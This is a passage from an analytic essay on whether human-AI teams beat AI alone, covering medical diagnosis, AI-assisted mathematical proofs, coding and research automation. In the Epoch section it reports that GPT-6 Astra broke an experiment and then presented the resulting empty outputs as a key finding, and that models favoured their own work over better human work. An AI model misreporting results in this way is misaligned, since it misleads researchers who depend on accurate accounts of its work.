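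Fact-checkers made a similar mistake in an experiment that a researcher described to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%. If such an estimate is accurate, people who override it without good evidence will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

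Doctors using GPT-4 have also scored below GPT-4 alone on diagnostic reasoning, with a median of 76% against 92%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Some of the gap probably comes from doctors wrongly overriding the model. But doctors also decide what to ask and how much of the case to pass on, and an incomplete question can get a worse answer. An AI that read the patient's record directly would avoid that loss, which would give the doctor better advice but leave them with one fewer task.

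A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies supports the general pattern. Teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two did better alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

### Letting a formula combine the opinions

A doctor's opinion can contain information that the AI lacks, even if the doctor is bad at deciding when to rely on it over the AI's. One remedy is to collect the two opinions separately and combine them with a formula.

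The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which the most reliable diagnoses came from pooling the opinions of several doctors and several AI models. Adding a single AI to a group of doctors substantially improved the result, and so did adding a doctor to a group of AIs. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making systematically different mistakes, so each can make up for the other's. The cases were written descriptions, which leave out anything a doctor might notice in person.

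Felipe Yáñez and colleagues combined human and AI opinions using a formula that weights each opinion by its confidence. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that the combination can beat either partner, even at tasks where the AI is better than people.

For example, suppose an AI puts the odds that a patient has a disease at 9 to 1. A doctor independently thinks the patient is healthy, and past cases show that such an opinion should divide the odds by 4. The combined odds are 2.25 to 1, so the AI's diagnosis stands. If the AI had put the odds at 1.5 to 1, the combined odds would be about 0.4 to 1, and the diagnosis would change to healthy. The doctor's opinion changes the diagnosis only when the AI has low confidence. The fact-checkers failed to distinguish such cases from those where the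 AI had high confidence.

This is the best evidence that people can still improve the judgements of a stronger AI. But the doctor has to examine every case without seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise their opinions aren't independent. That takes as much work as having no AI. The benefit also shrinks as the AI becomes more confident and accurate. If its odds are 99 to 1, the same opinion from the doctor lowers them to about 25 to 1, which doesn't change the judgement. A hospital could reduce the work by asking for a doctor's opinion only when the AI's confidence is low.

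### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They ask for information, order tests, propose and debate diagnoses, and track the cost of the tests.

The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General practitioners and general internists were right in 22% of cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Its diagnoses also cost a third to a half as much as the doctors'.

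These differences are large, but the study did not include the specialists or teams of specialists who would normally handle the hardest cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. Textbooks and the internet alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which shows how much comparing AI with unaided people can exaggerate its lead. The typical emergency cases are therefore a better test of ordinary doctors, and the AI still clearly won on those.

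The study didn't test doctors working with MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether a doctor would improve on the system's diagnoses. Under the override condition, the share of the system's errors that the doctor corrects would have to be nearly five times the share of its correct answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. A generalist who solves 36% of such cases would probably struggle to do that, but a specialist in the relevant disease might succeed.

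Developers can also use more AI for the second opinion, as Microsoft did with its panel. According to IT之家, the study's own data show that much of the system's ability came from better underlying models, and that the panel added to it. Future models should therefore further raise the standard doctors have to meet, even if Microsoft changes nothing else in the system.

All the cases were simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

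### The case for leaving the doctor out

Two months earlier, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors had argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that a doctor's review may soon make AI's work worse. They disagreed with the physician Robert Wachter, who had predicted that patients would get the best care from doctors with AI and that care from AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". In the opening of their essay, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they write that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

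Their argument has two steps, and the first is that AI is better than doctors. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's system AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the human doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. Such figures probably overstate the gap. The doctors in the AMIE study had to talk to actors through an unfamiliar text chat, which suits a language model much better than a doctor.

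The second step in the argument is that a team does worse than AI alone once AI is consistently better than people. This step is based on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies. The argument includes two explanations for the pattern, according to Medical Economics. The first is that people distrust advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate, a tendency that appeared in about 75% of studies and was strongest among experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skills, as researchers have already observed in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

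These causes may change in opposite directions over time. Doctors might override good advice less often as they see it turn out to be right, as one would expect from the work of Berger and colleagues, while their loss of skill should get worse. A hospital could end up with doctors who rarely make the AI's answers worse but also rarely correct them, so that involving them mostly adds delay.

The second step is also weaker than the first because it applies to medicine an average from many fields, mostly from teams in which the person makes the final decision. Emanuel and colleagues themselves make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors working with AI do best because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

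epocrates notes another weakness. Emanuel and colleagues set aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But the models in the studies they rely on are out of date too. Newer models are better, so this probably makes their claim that AI beats doctors stronger. It says less about teams, since doctors with a newer model would also do better than the doctors in those studies. Two of the four authors have a financial interest as well. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that offers care by AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

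The American Medical Association disagreed publicly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors have to be involved, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most patients today may well not want that. Their preference is a reason to keep doctors involved even if doctors make diagnoses slightly worse, but it is not evidence that doctors improve diagnoses.

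### From diagnoses to patients

Better diagnoses matter to patients only if they lead to better treatment. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that medicine has made the mistake of overlooking this kind of gap before, when hospitals adopted quality measures that were easy to record but had little effect on health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system advised clinicians treating real patients. The clinicians' notes on diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the system. The trial had no AI-alone arm, but its result is a problem for advocates of both teams and AI alone, because it shows that better notes may do little for patients.

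AI has produced a more tangible benefit when it makes frequent decisions based on a clear measurement. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Part of the AI's advantage may be that it was available every day. Nobody tested whether having a doctor review each change would have helped, but it would almost certainly have slowed the process.

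Doctors and AI can also divide the patients between them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a comparison of AI with doctors in virtual urgent care, where the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The essay describes this as a limitation, especially since the cases were simple. It could also be useful, because a clinic could send those patients to a doctor and let the AI handle the others. That would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. The experts who judged the recommendations knew which ones came from the AI, and this could have influenced their verdicts.

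Breast screening has taken this approach furthest. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers AI's most important contribution to medicine so far to be more accurate reading of medical images, and notes that randomised trials support it. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In trials of divided reading, an AI sorts the scans by risk, then one radiologist reads the low-risk scans and two read the rest. These trials involve real patients. Both arms include radiologists, so the trials compare a human-AI team with people alone.

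Such a team might change as its AI improves. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and the AI puts 90,000 of them, including 60 with cancer, in the low-risk group. The radiologists now do 110,000 readings instead of 200,000. If they find half of the cancers in the low-risk group, they find one for every 3,000 readings in that group. With a better AI that leaves only six cancers there, they would find one for every 30,000. The programme might then reasonably leave nine tenths of its scans to AI alone, while radiologists keep reading the other tenth, where their opinion still changes the result.

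## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked by machine

Hospitals need doctors to review an AI's diagnoses partly because they can't easily tell which are right. Mathematicians can easily test a proof written in a proof assistant such as Lean. People or AI systems write the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the code, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A person who reviews an accepted proof has almost no errors left to repair, so under the override condition the review can hardly help.

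The most extreme example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and until recently the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Nobody has read all of it, but Lean's checker and four independently written kernels accepted the proof. A day after the release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in it.

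The only thing people still had to check was whether the definitions were the ones mathematicians intended, because a kernel can't check that. Volunteers read the relevant Mathlib definitions and confirmed that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the definitions takes the same time whether the proof has ten lines or 17 million.

Since little is left for people to check, the main way they can contribute to a proof is by steering the AI. They did far more of this for some of the largest results of autumn 2026 than for others.

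### From a single prompt to six weeks of steering

| Result | Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts on 372 problems | 6 October | Chose about 4,000 problems and mostly wrote one prompt for each |
| Core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT | 16 October | Gave no input while the model found it |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | Chose the problem; people disagree about where the method came from |
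| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | 20 November | Worked on the problem together with several AI systems |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Chose the approach and steered Claude for about six weeks |

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The results were the work of AI alone wherever nobody stepped in after the first prompt. The Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A person still needs to check the others, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

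Nobody gave the same 4,000 problems to human-AI teams, so we don't know how much a mathematician's guidance would have raised the 9%. Even if teams would have solved more problems, AI alone was much faster, since a mathematician who spent one week on each problem would have needed 77 years.

The 3-SAT result involved even less human steering. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs exponentially many steps, with an exponent proportional to *n*. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof released on 26 October. Anthropic then posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude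 model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity. People may therefore still improve a result after AI has found it, although those researchers could use AI too.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI showed in September that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work if all of them ran the whole time.

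According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Willison writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, before a breakthrough on 15 August.

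If OpenAI's agents found the method themselves, AI alone solved a Millennium problem from start to finish. If OpenAI had already heard of the method, the 88-hour run still shows that AI alone can complete a proof very quickly, but a human-AI team would have made the choice that directed the agents' search. Even a rumour that an approach works would help someone decide how to use 100 years of computing.

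On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this would have been huge news if the Riemann proof had not appeared the same day. This human-AI team went further than OpenAI's agents had ten weeks earlier, but AI models had improved in the meantime, and the team could study OpenAI's proof.

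### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Alpöge and Claude started from one of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov.

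Stepanov's method counts points using a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a zero as ten if the polynomial vanishes there ten times over. So if one can build a polynomial of that degree that vanishes ten times over at every point of interest, there are at most 100 of those points. But whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times over. Alpöge wrote that finding one is something like differentiating whole numbers.

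Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got past this. Alpöge had them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. There they tried chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, so that each link would imitate one more repetition of a zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

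The dates fit this description. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reproduces a rough timeline that Claude compiled for Alpöge's note. Its 20 entries start on 6 October, and none begins between 21 October and 14 November. Eight entries, including the chain of theta lifts, are dated 15 November, and the full result follows a day later. If the dates are roughly right, the steering took weeks and much of the remaining work took about two days.

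Other people also contributed, at least to Alpöge's work with Claude in general. According to 听雨, who draws on a profile in Scientific American, Alpöge picks a problem, sends a group of Claude agents in a chosen direction and shows promising results to a few trusted experts, whose comments guide the next attempt. Claude sometimes produces thousands of pages of calculation that even specialists can't follow, so Alpöge has another AI model turn them into mathematics that the specialists can discuss.

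AI working with little guidance also contributed. The first entry in the timeline is a determinant, a kind of algebraic formula, in the style of Stepanov, which Mowshowitz traces to OpenAI's announcement of 6 October. Häggström (2026) mentions in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that one of the 722 manuscripts dealt with a weaker form of the hypothesis. Somebody had to recognise that this work could lead to the full proof, and Alpöge was unusually well prepared to do so because he had planned to attack the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

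His account is the best available evidence, but he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he released the proof just after the company's stock-market debut. Anthropic benefits if readers give Claude most of the credit, though he also had reasons to emphasise his own part. He denies the cynical interpretation of the timing. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, complains that the announcement focuses on Claude and treats people as marginal. The note's tone may well exaggerate Claude's role, but the saved conversations could confirm its specific claims, such as who suggested √*X*.

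### Whether Claude could have done it alone

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, thinks current AI could not have solved the Riemann Hypothesis on its own. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, drove the process and didn't just type "Solve Riemann" and wait for the answer. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who credits Alpöge with making all the right choices at the right time. Marcus also infers that artificial general intelligence has not arrived, since it would not have needed the mathematician.

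Alpöge clearly shaped this proof, but that doesn't show he was needed to find one. A chess engine that wins with a grandmaster steering it might also have won alone. Marcus also calls the proof inelegant because of a page count that Alpöge has since explained was a joke.

听雨 describes commenters who think the human part was small, saying that Claude proved the hypothesis and Alpöge merely pulled the trigger. This view is no better supported than Marcus's, but there is a serious argument that AI could soon do Alpöge's part. Claude supplied at least one of the decisive ideas, an OpenAI model supplied the starting point, and AI systems have begun to steer each other.

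An earlier attempt gives some evidence for both sides. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an internal research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but raised the best known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

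The person in charge, Jarred Sumner, mostly sent Claude encouragement such as "keep going". The resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, gives him more credit, for posing the problem and guiding the investigation. But Claude did much of the steering. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of a sub-agent that worked for three and a half hours one night on instructions from another instance of Claude, not a person. It found that the route it had been told to explore led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Marcus credits Alpöge with this kind of steering, in which a bad idea is dropped and another is tried.

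Claude failed to prove the hypothesis with little human steering in August and succeeded with expert steering in November. This is some evidence for human-AI teams, but the steering may not explain the success, because the November attempt also had OpenAI's determinant to build on and probably used a different version of Claude and a different amount of computing.

Gibbons (2026) reports in *How do mathematicians verify a proof?* that Alessandro Masullo had worked on a generalisation of the hypothesis for over a decade. His draft proof, which did not involve AI, runs to more than 900 pages. Mowshowitz reports that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Comparing Masullo with the team suggests that AI made a mathematician much faster, which is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

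### What a rerun would have to look like

A fair test would give the October version of Claude the literature as it stood on 6 October, including OpenAI's manuscripts, and as much computing as Alpöge used. A person would ask for a proof and then give no further help. The model would need to work without internet access, because just knowing that a proof exists, or that it involves theta lifts, would be a large hint. Newer models will have that hint in their training data, so the test will get harder to run fairly as Anthropic retires its old models.

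One run would not be enough, since Claude could have a 50% chance of finding the proof alone and still fail. If 20 independent runs all failed, we could be fairly confident that its chance of success per run was below about 14%, because at 14% the probability of 20 failures in a row is only 5%.

Varying the amount of help would be more informative. Some runs would get only the hypothesis, others would also get Alpöge's toy setting, and others would get the analogous situation for whole numbers as well. If Claude usually succeeded once it had the toy setting, Alpöge's most valuable contribution would be that first choice, and his weeks of later steering would have added little. If it succeeded only with everything he provided, Marcus would be right about the October model.

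Even 20 failures would not show how long people will remain necessary. If the next model could find the proof alone, Alpöge's guidance would have led to the proof only a few months sooner. That is valuable to Alpöge and Anthropic, but the period in which human-AI teams outperform AI alone would still be short.

The Riemann hypothesis is also only one problem, and an unusual one. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress would be a better test of human-AI teams in general. Researchers could draw a few hundred at random, give half to the AI alone and half to the same AI with a mathematician, and compare how many each solves. This would count failed attempts too, instead of judging teams only by the success that made headlines.

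### Tao's and Fortnow's forecasts

In a March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, when AI would replace him completely. Tao answered that "hybrid human plus AIs will dominate mathematics for a lot longer". He gave no date because he thinks full replacement requires further breakthroughs and that nobody can predict when they will come.

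One of his reasons is that AI is very good at some things and terrible at others. Developers can reduce its errors by having several systems work together, but he thought AI still lacked some of what it would need to replace people fully. He associates AI with breadth, because it can try many methods on many problems, and people with depth.

Tao's other reason is that researchers moved on to other problems when earlier work was automated. A century ago, many mathematicians spent their time solving differential equations for physicists, which software now does in minutes. People once calculated tables of logarithms by hand. Sequencing one organism's genome used to take a geneticist an entire PhD and now costs about $1,000. He expects that within a decade AI will do much of what fills mathematicians' papers today, and that mathematicians will find this was not the most important part of their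 work.

Eight months is too short to refute a forecast of "a lot longer". Patel had proposed dating AI's dominance of mathematics to the year when someone who hears that a Millennium problem has been solved would be 95% sure that an AI had solved it autonomously. That was not yet true in 2026. AI agents may have solved one Millennium problem on their own, but a human-AI team solved the other. Hybrids therefore still dominate among the most famous results, but AI alone is probably ahead in the number of problems solved, because of OpenAI's 372.

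Tao's sense of how fast AI would progress has held up worse. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters were wrong too, giving a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, as was Claude, which gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within a 40-day window. Tao underestimated human-AI teams as well as AI alone, so his error doesn't count directly against his view of such teams. But it is a reason to doubt anyone's judgement, including Marcus's, about what AI still lacks.

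The historical argument also doesn't show that mathematicians can stay competitive after AI learns to prove theorems. When software took over differential equations, they could move on to proofs because software was bad at them. This time, they would need to find other work that they do better than AI.

Fortnow made a more cautious forecast in Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (August 2026). He defined mathematical AGI as the point at which, with rare exceptions, no human can solve a problem that AI can't, even if AI can't solve everything. He thought we would recognise that point only once we were well past it. He judged that AI had not reached it and might never fully do so. For the time being, he thought, mathematicians and AI did best together, as people and programs briefly did in chess.

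Fortnow's test compares AI with people working without AI. As in chess, AI could pass it while a mathematician with an AI still solves problems that the AI alone does not. Human-AI teams would become obsolete only later, when AI alone can solve every problem that a team can.

Fortnow compares AI to a good PhD student with very broad knowledge who still needs direction, encouragement and verification. Lean kernels now handle most of the verification. Sumner's encouragement was the message "keep going", which a few lines of code could send. Alpöge supplied direction for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody did for the core 3-SAT algorithm. Fortnow's description was therefore out of date in most respects within three months, although direction was probably always the most valuable of the three contributions.

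He also wrote that AI did not yet think outside the box, though the box was very large, and that he didn't expect a solution soon to P versus NP, the central open problem in his field. P versus NP is still open, but about two months after he wrote this, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets now put the chance of P versus NP being settled before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, though he considers the jump an overreaction.

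One of Fortnow's readers argued that AI's mathematical breakthroughs mostly combine ideas from separate fields, without inventing new concepts. The Riemann proof may be an example, since it joins Stepanov's method to a distant part of number theory. But Tao had told Patel that mathematicians value the hypothesis partly because proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so finding such a connection is part of what made the problem hard.

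### When proofs are cheap

Tao argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that if AI can produce proofs on request, people can still decide what to prove and try to understand the answers. He asked the audience to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to think about what mathematics is for, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

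Tao argues that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove a result and more about what he calls proof digestion. In his published lecture, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, he says this includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, as well as "canonicalization", which means giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, and Maier writes that nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in machine-checked mathematics, said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, a standard the Riemann argument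 doesn't yet meet.

Whether this keeps human-AI teams competitive depends on what the users of mathematics want. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who relies on them can now do so without understanding why the hypothesis is true. The Lean code is enough for these users, and understanding it afterwards doesn't change who proved the theorem.

Other users want an explanation, so AI alone and human-AI teams compete to provide one. Mathematicians may have an advantage because they know what their colleagues find confusing. But Alpöge already uses an AI model to translate Claude's output for specialists, and the argument for digestion doesn't show that people will remain better at explaining. It shows only that people are indispensable as the ones who understand. This could keep mathematics alive as a human activity, like chess, without making anyone better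 at proving theorems than AI alone. Fortnow notes that people still enjoy watching chess players who are weaker than the best programs, but doubts that they would feel the same about mathematicians.

A person can still set the goal by choosing the problems, even when AI does everything else. How much skill this takes depends on what each attempt costs. OpenAI could try about 4,000 problems with little more than a prompt each, so a poor choice cost almost nothing. A run with 10,000 agents is expensive, so choosing the right problem, or knowing which approach is about to work, is very valuable. As attempts get cheaper, judging which theorems are within reach will become much less valuable, but judging which are worth knowing will remain just as important.

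## Software and research work, where results are harder to judge

A computer can check a formal proof completely, but it can check most software and research only in part. Tests can show that a program runs and returns the expected answers, but not whether the program was worth writing or whether an experiment will teach anyone anything. If AI has an advantage in mathematics mostly because results there are easy to check, that advantage should shrink as work depends more on judgement.

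### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, so most of the code comes from human-AI teams, and these figures don't show that the centaur phase Amodei described has ended.

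Both figures are based on the amount of code, which is a poor measure of its value. A thousand lines of routine tests count for a thousand times as much as one line that fixes a serious fault. Now that code takes less effort to produce, engineers also ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises Claude's share even if people's own code is as valuable as ever. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic said in June that the increase in code per engineer, then eightfold, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A survey of 130 employees put the gain at about fourfold, and the company thought the real number was somewhat lower.

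Research has sped up even less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, although Claude wrote a large majority of the code. If coding used to take half of a project's time, doing it 45 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that by November, evaluators were saying Anthropic's pace had doubled.

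Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Tokenfeed reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the problems human reviewers missed. That is a good reason to add an AI check, but to replace the human reviewers, Claude would also have to catch the problems they catch now.

In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the 26% depends on what those models classified as led by Claude. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated February's figure too. But Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still produce much less than a quarter of its value, for instance if people kept the most important projects for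 themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions outside the company between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person still made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This may be because experts bring tasks that suit AI better. But if the difference comes from their instructions, a knowledgeable person can make AI more productive without writing any code.

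### METR's developer trials

Usage figures can't show how the same work would have gone without AI. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

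The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to be careful with surveys, including the one in which Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these numbers probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

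It was hard to find programmers willing to work without AI, even for pay. In that sense, programmers with AI have outcompeted programmers without it. But neither of METR's trials had an AI-alone arm, so they measured augmentation (whether programmers do better with AI than without it) and not synergy (whether the team also outperforms AI alone).

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested AI models on work that its employees do, without human help. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

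In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The paper calls this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. As in the 20-step example, getting most of the work right isn't enough if someone has to find and fix the rest.

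The models did better at coding and data analysis than at design and interpretation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran without errors, so an automatic test might well have passed it. A researcher who looked at the empty answers would probably have noticed the mistake in minutes, and people remain useful when they can make quick corrections like this.

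In November, Hong (2026) graded six newer models by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a system meant to replace a human reviewer.

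Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. A company that would normally hire a contractor for this work could therefore use AI alone, but Epoch could not, because it wants the work done to an employee's standard.

The result that no model passed any task also understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models could keep failing every task in the test while taking over more of Epoch's work.

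### Research with a score to improve

Some research has a target that a computer can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could keep trying for up to 48 hours and see one another's results.

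For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost $128, at about $4 an hour each, plus the cost of training the models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

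The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while a researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the model without damaging its general abilities, a problem a researcher might have fixed after one trial run. Picking the best of 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score, by about 5 points if chance typically moves a score by 2.

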